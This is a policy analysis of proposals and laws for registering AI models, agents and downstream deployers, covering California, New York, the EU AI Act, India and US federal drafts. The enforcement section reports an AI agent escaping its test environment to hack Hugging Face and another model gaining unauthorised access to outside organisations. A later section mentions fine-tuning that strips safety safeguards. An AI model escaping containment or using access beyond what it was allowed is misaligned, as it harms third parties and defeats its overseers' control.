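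The off-switch is also weakest for open models, because nobody can recall published weights. A law-abiding company would stop using its copy, but other people's copies would keep running. McKernon and colleagues suggest that open models may need stricter checks before release. They also propose recording how open each model is, so that later rules can treat models differently on that basis.

Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of an open-weight model that it uses only internally. She treats the question as less pressing because open-weight models were then much smaller than GPT-4 and so fell below the threshold. They have since grown much larger, so anyone drafting the ban today would have to settle the question.

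### Registering AI agents

Hadfield's 2026 article extends registration to AI agents, systems that take a general instruction, plan how to carry it out and act on the plan, for example by sending emails or signing contracts. A register of agents would mainly help people find out whom to sue, while a register of models is meant to inform the government. If an agent orders a warehouse full of stock and nobody pays, the seller has to find someone responsible. Company law already deals with this by making companies register an address and a person who will accept legal papers. Agents could likewise carry a public identifier linked to an accountable person or business.

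Anyone dealing with an agent might have to check that it is registered, so the state could cut off a misbehaving agent by revoking its registration. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that legislatures will one day let agents own property and be sued in their own right, as companies can. If they do, a register would have to link each agent to its own assets and obligations.

Several more detailed schemes have followed. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, writing in AI Frontiers, would have each agent register through a third party that ties it to a responsible person. The agent would carry a pseudonymous identifier that, like a licence plate, hides that person's identity in everyday dealings. They want the system to handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years, so the register would be much larger than a list of models. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, would make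 registration voluntary and encourage it with legal protections. The top tier would require a bond, money pledged in advance against possible claims.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a computer system, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. They propose registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified legal person.

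In the United States, a discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner would require companies that offer AI agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents could represent a user, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, adds that the FTC could remove companies that break the rules. The duty would fall on whoever operates or offers the agent, including companies that build on someone else's model.

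### The nearest laws: California and New York

California and New York both have laws aimed at developers of the largest models, though neither state has adopted the full 2023 proposal. The laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026. Both apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

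| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration | None | Large frontier developers file a disclosure statement |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers report within 15 days | All frontier developers report within 72 hours |
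| Risks from internal use | Large frontier developers send summaries, normally every three months | Same |
| Maximum penalties for large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus $1,000 a day for not filing the statement |
| Duties on customers | None | None, on the better reading |

California's SB 53, now in effect, requires a developer to publish a report on its own website before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Customers can read these reports but have no duty to look for them, and California keeps no official register against which they could check a supplier.

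The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Among other things, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Customers would need to be able to verify this if California banned the use of unregistered models.

New York's law is closer to the 2023 proposal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change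 or the model gets a new owner.

The law registers companies, and the statement they file does not have to describe any model. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed, so a customer could look up its supplier but not the particular model it was buying. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue won't be on the list, even if its model is very large. The fine for failing to file is also small. At $1,000 a day, it comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the $500 million revenue threshold, although the act's other penalties may apply too.

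The daily fine might worry customers because it applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model in New York without a current disclosure. The act defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, or for combination with other software, and a company that sells a chatbot built on someone else's model arguably does this. But the fine runs for each day that an entity fails to file a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires only large frontier developers to file. The better reading is therefore that customers aren't liable for the fine. The act also doesn't require them to consult the list, so it lacks the feature that was supposed to make the 2023 register self-enforcing. The new office can make rules under the act and could use them to clarify the wording.

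Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which describes the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of bills up to June 2026, found that states had passed modest measures that mirror existing industry practice, while the most demanding ones had made little progress. Fining customers for using unregistered models would go well beyond that practice, so the finding suggests it would be hard to pass.

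### Federal proposals

The United States briefly had a federal notification rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share certain safety test results. No model had reached that threshold by September 2024, when McKernon and colleagues published their design. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025. The June 2026 executive order relies on voluntary cooperation.

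Members of Congress have since proposed compulsory rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. In July 2026 Obernolte followed it with a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register and undergo an annual independent audit. These criteria would cover a heavily funded company with little revenue so far, which New York's $500 million revenue threshold would miss.

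Two other proposals cover only reporting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

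*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that goes further. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Officials would then have something like Hadfield's off-switch, which they could use by direct order without waiting for customers to check a register. The draft would also override state AI laws, so if Congress passed it, New York's disclosure rule might end before anyone learns how well it works.

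## The case for duties on the model's maker: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts duties directly on model developers and requires them to inform the companies that build on their models. China's filed-model rule and the proposed ban on unregistered models instead put pressure on developers through their customers.

The argument for placing duties on the developer is that it knows the model best and is the only one that can fix it at the source. Suppose a popular model tends to invent figures when someone asks about a bill. Each deployer could add a filter to its own product, but the developer could retrain the model and improve every product that moves to the new version. If the law covered only deployers, thousands of companies would have to look for the same flaw separately, most of them with less information and expertise than the developer.

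Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that duties should be divided based partly on what each company can control and foresee. A developer controls the model's design and can foresee general risks, such as disinformation or help with writing malware. A company using a finished product controls who works with it, for which tasks, and whether a person checks the results. Teichmann would therefore make developers responsible for the model's safety and transparency, and have the companies that adapt or use it manage the risks of each use.

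While the EU was drafting the Act, Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, objected that no developer can guarantee a model will work well and fairly in every later product. One language model might search legal documents, write advertisements or grade essays. Engler wanted developers to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its data and training, to any company that uses it for a high-risk purpose such as hiring or medicine. That company could then test the model without limit and take full legal responsibility for the result. Engler thought API access might be the worst arrangement for safety, partly because customers pay by the amount of data they send, which discourages extensive testing.

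Engler's plan suits a medical device maker with its own laboratory better than it suits the electricity supplier behind Ask Elly. The supplier has downloaded its model's weights and can test them as often as it likes. But it has no AI researchers, and it can't work out from the weights what the developer trained the model on. Someone still has to make the developer document the training data. The Act does this for many models, though it seldom makes developers hand over the models themselves.

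### From regulating uses to regulating models

The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by use. It would have put strict duties on companies that built systems for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or scoring people's credit. This approach fitted foundation models badly because they have no fixed use.

During 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, drafted requirements for general-purpose AI. It settled its position on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. The European Parliament followed in June 2023, and the two reached a provisional agreement that December. The final Act, in force since August 2024, keeps the list of high-risk uses and adds a separate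 chapter on models.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Omnibus left the duties on model developers in place, so until December 2027 the Act will require much more documentation from the makers of models than from the makers of high-risk systems.

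The Act moves information along the supply chain in six main ways:

| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | Model developer | AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2025 |
| Information for building on the model (Article 53) | Model developer | Companies that build it into products | August 2025 |
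| Notice of a model with systemic risk (Article 52) | Model developer | European Commission | August 2025 |
| Written agreement about a high-risk product (Article 25) | Product maker and its suppliers | Each other | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Register entry (Articles 49 and 71) | Product maker, and public bodies that use the product | EU database, mostly public | August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |
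| Complaint about a developer (Article 89) | Product maker | European Commission | August 2026 |

Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What a developer must write down

*Article 53* of the amended Act, published online by the European Commission, requires a developer to keep technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. Annex XI, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training compute and energy consumption. The developer has to share this documentation only when asked by a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

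The developer must prepare a second, shorter set of information for companies that plan to build the model into their own systems. It must explain what the model can and cannot do and enable these companies to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its licence, the technical means of integrating it, the maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Test results are not on the list, though a developer could hardly explain a model's limitations without using some. Developers may also protect their trade secrets, so a customer may get a fairly general description.

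The developer must also publish a summary of the content it used for training and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

None of this shows an authority which products use a model. Annex XI requires the developer to list the types of AI system the model can go into, but not its customers. The AI Office could therefore hold a developer's complete file and still not know that a particular bank or electricity supplier depends on the model.

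The Act also exempts many open-weight models from both sets of documentation. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. Teichmann justifies the exemption by arguing that a developer who gives a model away also gives up control over what people do with it. That is a good reason not to hold the developer responsible for every later use, but a weaker one for excusing it from documentation, because the developer still knows how it trained the model and users cannot get that information from anyone else.

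This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their developers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must keep an up-to-date public list of models with systemic risk. This list is the closest the Act comes to the register that Hadfield and colleagues proposed, but customers have no duty to consult it, and it omits all other general-purpose models.

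### Cooperation on high-risk products

A company that builds a high-risk product often needs more than the standard information from its suppliers. To show that a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, for instance, it may need to run tests that its supplier normally doesn't allow. Article 25 therefore requires the company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act.

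The Omnibus strengthened this article by adding "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide, which removes any doubt that model developers count as suppliers. It also allowed fines for breaches, which under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Article 25 also makes a company legally responsible for an AI system if it turns someone else's ordinary system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to assess job applicants. The original maker must cooperate, and the Omnibus now specifies that this includes providing adequate documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. This goes some way towards Engler's proposal. But the original maker can avoid the duty by clearly stating that customers may not change its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious company might include that statement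 in all its terms of use.

### What the public register leaves out

The maker of a system intended for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III must register it in a largely public EU database before launch. The Act does not require the database entry to name the model the system is built on.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists 13 items of information about a high-risk system. They include the system maker's name and address, the system's trade name, its purpose, the countries where it is available and its instructions for use. The maker might mention the underlying model when describing the system's components or "operating logic", but could complete every field without doing so.

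The model should appear in the technical documentation that the maker of a high-risk system prepares. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, that documentation must describe how the company developed the system, including any third-party pre-trained systems it used and how it integrated or modified them. Only officials can request this documentation.

An official who suspects a particular product can therefore find out which model it is built on, but can't search the register for every product that uses a model known to be flawed. To find those products, the official would have to request documentation from one product maker after another or ask the model's developer for a list of its customers. China's CAC, by contrast, requires products that call a filed model to display the model's name.

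Adding the name of the underlying model to Annex VIII would be a small change for companies, since they need the name for their technical documentation anyway. But it would probably take new legislation. The Act lets the Commission update several annexes by itself, including those on technical documentation, but not Annex VIII.

The register has other gaps, which the European Commission's *Article 49* sets out:

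- Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system, but private companies that use one don't have to.
- Police, migration and border-control systems go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.
- Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, go into national registers instead.

Some systems have a use on the high-risk list but pose no significant risk, perhaps because they only do a narrow clerical task. Their makers can decide for themselves that the strict rules don't apply, but they must still register. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (November 2025) would have abolished this requirement. Parliament and the Council kept it in the final Omnibus but shortened the form. Makers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system low-risk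 or list the countries where they offer it. They still have to state which legal exception they rely on, and authorities can ask for the full assessment.

The registration duty also took effect before the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Digital Policy Alert notes that the duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed other parts of the chapter on high-risk systems but not this one. The classification rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so until then a company can reasonably argue that it has nothing to register.

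### Complaints from companies that build on models

A company that builds on a model may be the first to notice that the developer's documentation is missing or wrong. *Article 89* gives such companies the right to complain about the developer. On 31 July 2026 the European Commission opened a form for these complaints, described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The complaint must describe the facts and explain which duties the company thinks the developer has broken.

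Ordinary users have no equivalent right. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the public can use its form only for complaints about AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, not to report breaches of a model developer's duties. Someone who works with a developer can use a separate, confidential whistleblower channel.

The right to complain gives the Commission thousands of potential informants who use these models every day. But a small company may hesitate to accuse a supplier it can't easily replace. It also has to know enough about the model to recognise a breach, which is harder when the developer discloses little.

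### Who supervises the model and who supervises the product

The Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, through the AI Office. National authorities supervise most of the products that companies build on those models.

Article 75 makes an exception when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the product. The AI Office already had some powers over such products, and the Omnibus made it their only supervisor under the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office now also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect these companies' premises, order them to give access to their systems and impose daily penalties if they refuse. Even when one company made both the model and the product, national authorities still supervise some areas, including critical infrastructure,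 the courts and many bank systems.

This division works well for a company such as Google, which develops the Gemini models and sells the Gemini app. The AI Office can examine the model and the app together and trace a fault from one to the other. But if a start-up builds an app on Gemini, the AI Office supervises the model, and an authority in one of the 27 member states supervises the app. The Act therefore splits supervision when regulators are least likely to know which model a product uses.

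The Act does connect the two levels. If a national authority investigating a high-risk product can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office under *Article 75, EU AI Act*. The Office must then provide whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This helps once an investigation has begun, but it doesn't give the authority routine access to the developer's file. It also doesn't cover the great majority of products, which fall outside the high-risk category.

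Many member states have been slow to set up their part of the supervisory system. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission about their single contact point for AI supervision, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the business outlet Yicai (第一财经).

### Ask Elly under the Act

Under the Act, the electricity supplier is both the "provider" of Ask Elly and its "deployer", because it built the chatbot and uses it in its own business.

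Answering questions about bills is not a high-risk use, so the supplier doesn't have to register Ask Elly or prepare technical documentation for officials. It must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI system and mark the generated text in a way software can detect. If Ask Elly was on the market before August 2026, the supplier had until 2 December 2026 to add those marks. Neither duty requires the supplier to name the model, so the energy regulator's staff would have to ask which one it uses, using whatever powers national energy law gives them.

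Fine-tuning a model usually doesn't give the supplier a model developer's duties either. The European Commission says companies that modify a model become model providers only in exceptional cases. Its guidelines set the indicative threshold at a modification that uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

The information a supplier can get about its model depends on how the developer released it. If the model is open-source and has no systemic risk, the developer does not have to give the supplier any documentation. The supplier can read whatever the developer chose to publish, along with the public summary of the training content if the developer has complied with the Act. If the model has systemic risk, the supplier is entitled to the information in Annex XII, and the AI Office can obtain a detailed file.

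A small change in purpose could add considerably to the supplier's duties. Suppose that in 2028 the supplier launches a version of Ask Elly that scores customers' creditworthiness before offering them payment by instalments. Credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, so the supplier would have to register the new version, assess its risks and document the downloaded model. Anyone could then look up Ask Elly's purpose in the EU database, but perhaps not which model it is built on.

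The supplier would also need a written agreement with the model's developer, which doesn't know the supplier exists. Article 25 exempts publishers of free and open-source components from this requirement, but expressly excludes general-purpose models from the exemption. The developer of an ordinary open-source model therefore needs an agreement with each user that builds a high-risk product, even though it owes its users no standard documentation under Article 53. Standard terms attached to the download might be enough, but the Act doesn't settle the point.

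### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers had a year to adapt to their duties before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order developers to reduce risks and, if necessary, have a model taken off the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

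The Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources but doesn't specify an amount.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative, but says that in the requests the office assumed developers had already worked out whether their models were covered and prepared the necessary documents. The office asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions.

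*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the letters went to more than 30 recipients. One set of requests covered safety, and another covered copyright and transparency, aimed especially at developers that had skipped the earlier voluntary talks or published no training summary. The small number of recipients supports one practical argument for regulating developers. A modest office can write to a large share of them within weeks, which it could never do with every company that builds on their models.

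Two incidents during the summer added pressure on the Commission. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from "a corporate blog post".

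On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU. Officials would need to know this to carry out a recall. A recall would also affect many companies that build on the models, and officials have no list of those companies' products.

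In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had asked the companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents, partly because of how it treats models that developers use internally. Accounts of enforcement published up to early December describe requests and warnings, but no fines or recalls.

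## The case against registering companies that build on models

Sceptics of registration see no reason for the electricity supplier behind the chatbot Ask Elly to report to an AI regulator, since the worst the chatbot is likely to do is misquote a bill. The energy regulator can already punish the supplier if the chatbot misleads customers, and the supplier probably lacks the skill to fix the underlying model if it is dangerous. Thousands of companies are in the same position. Many are small, and a duty that looks trivial for a large firm could keep a small one from launching a product.

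Sceptics propose alternatives that a government could combine. It could punish harmful uses of AI under existing law, regulate only the few companies that develop the most powerful systems, and rely on the courts and voluntary guidance for everyone further down the supply chain.

### Punishing harmful uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the law already forbids many of the ways people might misuse AI, such as identity fraud or sharing images of child sexual abuse. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster uses a chatbot or a telephone. People who would regulate how AI is used want developers to be free to experiment without licences or technical standards. They could add that a bank supervisor can recognise and punish unfair lending without knowing which model the bank used.

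In *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, Howell (2024) compares AI developers to artists and carmakers. If artists were liable for any harm from works that others derived from theirs, few would release anything. If a carmaker had to prevent anyone from driving a bomb into a crowded market, it would need to keep control of every car it sold. Howell argues that the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, put AI developers in much the same position. A developer that fears liability for products others build on its model can't safely publish that model.

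Registration doesn't have to create any liability, so this is a good argument against unlimited liability but not against registration. Governments register cars without making carmakers liable for car bombings. The registers help manufacturers find owners when brakes turn out to be faulty. A record of which products use which model would similarly help a developer find the companies affected by a flaw in its model.

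New rules for particular uses can burden deployers far more than a register would. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. It would have required companies to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things like jobs, loans or health care. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that it arguably covered the algorithm that chooses who sees a job advertisement on social media. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business having to write both documents before posting such an advertisement. They also say the bill exempted small businesses, but a medium-sized employer would have had the same problem.

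Critics also worry that registration paperwork would move decisions about AI up to senior management, whereas new technologies usually spread best when many people can try them. And they doubt that rules on companies that use models can deal with the gravest risks. Such a company has little chance of detecting that a model is deceptive, because the deception would have arisen in training.

Existing law works best when one company harms someone and the victim notices. But if the same model misleads the customers of a bank, an insurer and an electricity supplier, three regulators might each investigate one company without learning that all three companies use the same model.

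### Regulating a few large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models or uses. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced, general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They count only five to ten American firms that develop such systems. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.

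Supporters of a threshold based on annual spending distrust one based on training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many of the leading models in mathematics and coding, even though it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047. Annual spending changes less abruptly than training methods, and legislators without technical expertise can understand it.

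Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. American law often regulates banks as companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines one by one because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. They leave open how strict the rules should be, but suggest that a developer might regularly report any dangerous new capabilities it has found and how it tested for them.

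A developer could try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few developers to watch, such tricks would be obvious. Dangerous capabilities might also spread to much cheaper models, in which case a law for the largest companies would miss many of the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this objection.

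Ask Elly's supplier would have no obligations to the government under this plan. Ball and Ramakrishnan see that as an advantage, because governments have few technical experts and shouldn't spread them over thousands of small companies. But their proposal includes no way to find out which products depend on a model. A developer could list its paying customers if the law required it, but the developer of Ask Elly's model doesn't know that the supplier exists.

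### Courts and voluntary guidance

Tort law lets people claim compensation from those who harm them, and it requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. Williams and colleagues see advantages in relying on tort law. Courts can deal with harms that legislators did not foresee, and companies that harm nobody may have lower compliance costs. Legislators could clarify how the law applies to companies that modify models, or make courts presume that such a company is responsible unless it shows otherwise.

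The drawbacks appear when somebody has to sue. Suppose Ask Elly gives a customer bad advice about a fuse box and the house burns down. The customer would have to prove that the supplier or the developer was careless and that this caused the fire, even though those companies hold nearly all the evidence. Contracts between companies in the chain can also change which one bears the cost. Case law tends to develop slowly, so developers may have little reason to act before the first big judgments.

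Voluntary guidance needs no new legislation and lets a government try out a requirement before making it compulsory. Courts might also use it to decide what reasonable care means. Williams and colleagues would advise companies to modify a model only if its developer provides technical documentation and a way to report incidents. They would also advise companies to update that documentation to cover their own changes, and to assess any change they suspect has increased the risk before release. Getting thousands of companies with little time or money to follow this advice would be difficult.

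A light register would make both tools more useful. The customer's lawyer would know which model to ask about, and the government would know where to send its guidance.

### Why modifiers are hard to regulate

Williams and colleagues, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, share many of the sceptics' worries about cost. But they assume that governments will regulate model developers, and ask what happens when someone who modifies a model undoes the developer's work.

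Companies that modify a model can weaken its safeguards at little cost. Halawi and colleagues covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through an API so that it would act on harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident. Modifiers can also make a model more capable. Davidson and colleagues studied improvements that developers can make after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most of these raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

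Regulating those who modify models is hard partly because there are so many of them. About 1,000 organisations used Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI models in early 2023, and more than 18,000 did by the end of that year. By early 2025 Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Modifiers' aims and expertise also vary widely, and some want to cause harm, so no single set of rules would suit them all.

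Many companies that modify a model also know too little about the original. A company that fine-tunes through an API can't inspect the weights and may not notice that it has disabled a safeguard. But the original developer can't foresee everything its customers might do.

Williams and colleagues concede that verifiable cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce". Sceptics could fairly cite this, but it is weak evidence of safety because reports of AI misuse seldom identify the underlying model or establish whether anyone had modified it.

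One of the three policies the paper compares is to directly regulate companies that modify foundation models, so that officials can act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. Registration and documentation could be "light-touch" duties that help regulators identify these companies. But the costs would fall hardest on small firms, some of which might leave the market or ignore the law. There might also be too few experts to do the more demanding safety work properly.

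Another option is to make developers guard against modifications. A developer might have to vet its customers, monitor what they use for fine-tuning, or block fine-tuning above a limit such as 10% of the original training compute. Many developers already do some of this, and a regulator would have fewer companies to supervise. But much of it is impractical for models with open weights. Developers might also forbid useful modifications to protect themselves, or keep customers' chat logs long enough to violate their privacy.

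The remaining policy is to add no regulation and rely on tort law and guidance. Williams and colleagues think this may not be enough.

### Picking out the risky few

If governments do regulate modifiers, Williams and colleagues want them to leave most of them alone. A good test for choosing the rest would track risk closely, be easy to measure and hard to game, and avoid catching too many companies. None of the simple tests they consider does all of this:

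| Possible test | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the modifier | Easy to measure | Poor guide to risk |
| Compute used for the modification | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards, and companies can stop just below the limit |
| Fine-tuning on dangerous data, such as biological weapons research | Targets some of the riskiest changes | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
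| Improvement in the model's capabilities | Good guide to some risks | Requires testing, which can happen only after the modification |
| Compute used to train the original model | Fairly easy to measure if the developer discloses it | Ignores what the modifier changed |

They therefore suggest combining several tests. A modifier would have duties only if the law already covered the original model and the modifier either knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way or had some other reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons would include an explicit warning from the developer or heavy use of compute, perhaps a tenth of the amount that brings an original model under the law.

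A modifier that met these conditions would register with the authority and say which model it had modified, how, and what it intended to use the modified model for. It would also have to show that the risk remained acceptable, either because its changes made little difference or because it had added safeguards.

These duties would almost certainly not apply to Ask Elly's supplier. The supplier trained the model on customer-service transcripts, did not change its safeguards as far as it knows, and has no reason to expect a catastrophe. A company that just calls a model through an API would also be exempt, because the proposal covers only companies that modify models.

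Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance as a minimum. They expect that governments will need to make developers address the risks of modification, and may also need to impose duties on a small group of modifiers. Before imposing those duties, they want governments to investigate whether harms involving foundation models came from modified versions. Unlike the sceptics, they accept both regulation of developers and, if the harms persist, registration of some downstream companies.

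Registration is meant partly to teach regulators about companies that modify models, but the proposed register would mostly list companies that already suspect they have done something dangerous. Someone who strips out a model's safeguards for criminal purposes is unlikely to sign up. A regulator would learn more from a broad register with very few questions than from a narrow one with many.

### India's two-week permission rule

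India briefly tried a much stricter measure than a register. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued an advisory titled *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000*. It required platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any AI model that was "under-testing / unreliable". They also had to label the output as possibly unreliable and report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done. The advisory did not require them to disclose which models they used.

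India's AI advisory followed a dispute over Google Gemini's answer to whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist, according to *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024). Start-ups protested that only giant corporations could afford the testing and the approval process. *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (Internet Governance Project, 2024) records that other critics warned of a new "license-raj", a reference to the permits that once governed much of Indian business.

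On 4 March a minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on social media that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and exempted start-ups. Sinha thought the scope was still unclear. Indian IT law did not define "platform", "unreliable" had no settled technical meaning, and the advisory cited no law that let the ministry require permission. Chandrasekhar also presented permission as protection against liability, and Sinha wondered why start-ups should go without that protection.

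The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, explains that the new one dropped the permission and status report requirements but kept the labelling requirement. The firm considered the advisory non-binding. The text never included the exemption for start-ups.

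Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, praises the government for changing course quickly. But the episode is weak evidence for or against the cost argument, because the rule lasted only two weeks, too short a time to measure what compliance would have cost. Start-ups were also objecting to testing and government approval, and giving a model's name on a form involves neither. Founders couldn't tell from the advisory whether it applied to them, and had only a minister's social media post for reassurance. A carelessly drafted register could create the same uncertainty.

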